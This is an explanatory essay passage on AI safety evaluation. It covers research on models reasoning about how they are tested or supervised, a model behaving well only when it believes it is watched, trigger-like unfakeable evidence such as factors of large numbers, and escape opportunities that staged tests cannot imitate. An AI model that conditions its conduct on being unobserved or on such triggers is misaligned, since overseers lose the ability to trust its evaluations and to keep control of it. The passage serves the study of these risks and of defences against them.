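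Work by Apollo Research and OpenAI suggests this is a practical concern. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how often models reason about how a scenario is scored or supervised, rather than the scenario itself. This became more common in OpenAI's o3 during training meant to improve its capabilities, and newer models showed a similar increase. It appeared in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests, and later alignment training did not eliminate it. In some cases it became much rarer, but the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had stopped writing it down.

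Thinking about supervision can affect a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't conclude that it is in a test. It might follow an instruction because a monitor could catch a violation, and that reason applies in real use too, until the model believes that nobody is watching. Reasoning about supervision doesn't always lead to better behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it alongside both good and bad behaviour, and the model was sometimes wrong about what the test rewarded.

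More realistic scenarios would help to some extent. Developers can base them on records of real use, which have the loose ends and dull details that invented stories lack. The scenarios may not need to fool the model completely. If a model behaves well when it thinks it is being tested, and it often mistakes real situations for tests, it would behave well in those situations too. But this protection fails when the model is sure that a situation is real, and a more capable model will presumably be better at telling the difference.

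Training could also backfire by teaching the model more about what tests look like. If developers penalise the model whenever it mentions being tested, it may stop mentioning tests but still detect them, and developers would lose one of the few signs that it does.

Money and better simulators can make staged scenarios harder to recognise, but they can't make the stakes real. In training, developers can always stop the scenario, score it and start again. They may not be able to do that when a model has a real opportunity to escape their control, and the model might find evidence of this difference that nobody could fake.

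### Inputs that nobody can produce

One standard way to make a model reliable is adversarial training, in which a person or program searches for inputs that make the model behave badly and then trains the model on them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a deployed system may meet inputs that no such search could produce during training, which is a more general form of the point about unfakeable evidence.

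Developers can sometimes describe an input exactly but be unable to produce it for training. For example, anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 takes longer. For some published numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows the factors. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the correct factors of one of these numbers. Developers can't write that input, and fake factors wouldn't work because the model could easily check them by multiplying. The model would behave well in every test they could run, then misbehave if someone found the factors years later and gave them to it.

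Factors are only one example of evidence that the world has changed in a way developers can't imitate. Other examples are a scientific discovery they haven't made, or a long and consistent record of events that have not happened yet. A model may behave differently on such evidence without having planned to, simply because it learned a rule that fails there.

Regret-based selection can't find these inputs either, because a level has to exist before anyone can measure regret on it. A faster simulator might produce a few more, but there will always be some that are easy to recognise but too hard to generate. So the obstacle is one of principle, at least for methods that have to show the model each situation.

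Christiano proposes relaxing that requirement so that developers could train against a failure without being able to trigger it. The adversary would only have to describe a class of inputs, such as "the prompt contains the correct factors of this number", instead of producing an actual input. A separate check would then estimate whether the model would behave badly on an input that fitted the description, and training would penalise the model if so.

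The hard part is checking how the model would react to a described situation, because developers can't run the model on a description and watch what it does. They would have to infer its reaction from its internal workings, which nobody can yet do reliably for large neural networks. The descriptions would also have to cover the failures that matter, though describing a broad class of situations is much easier than constructing every situation in it.
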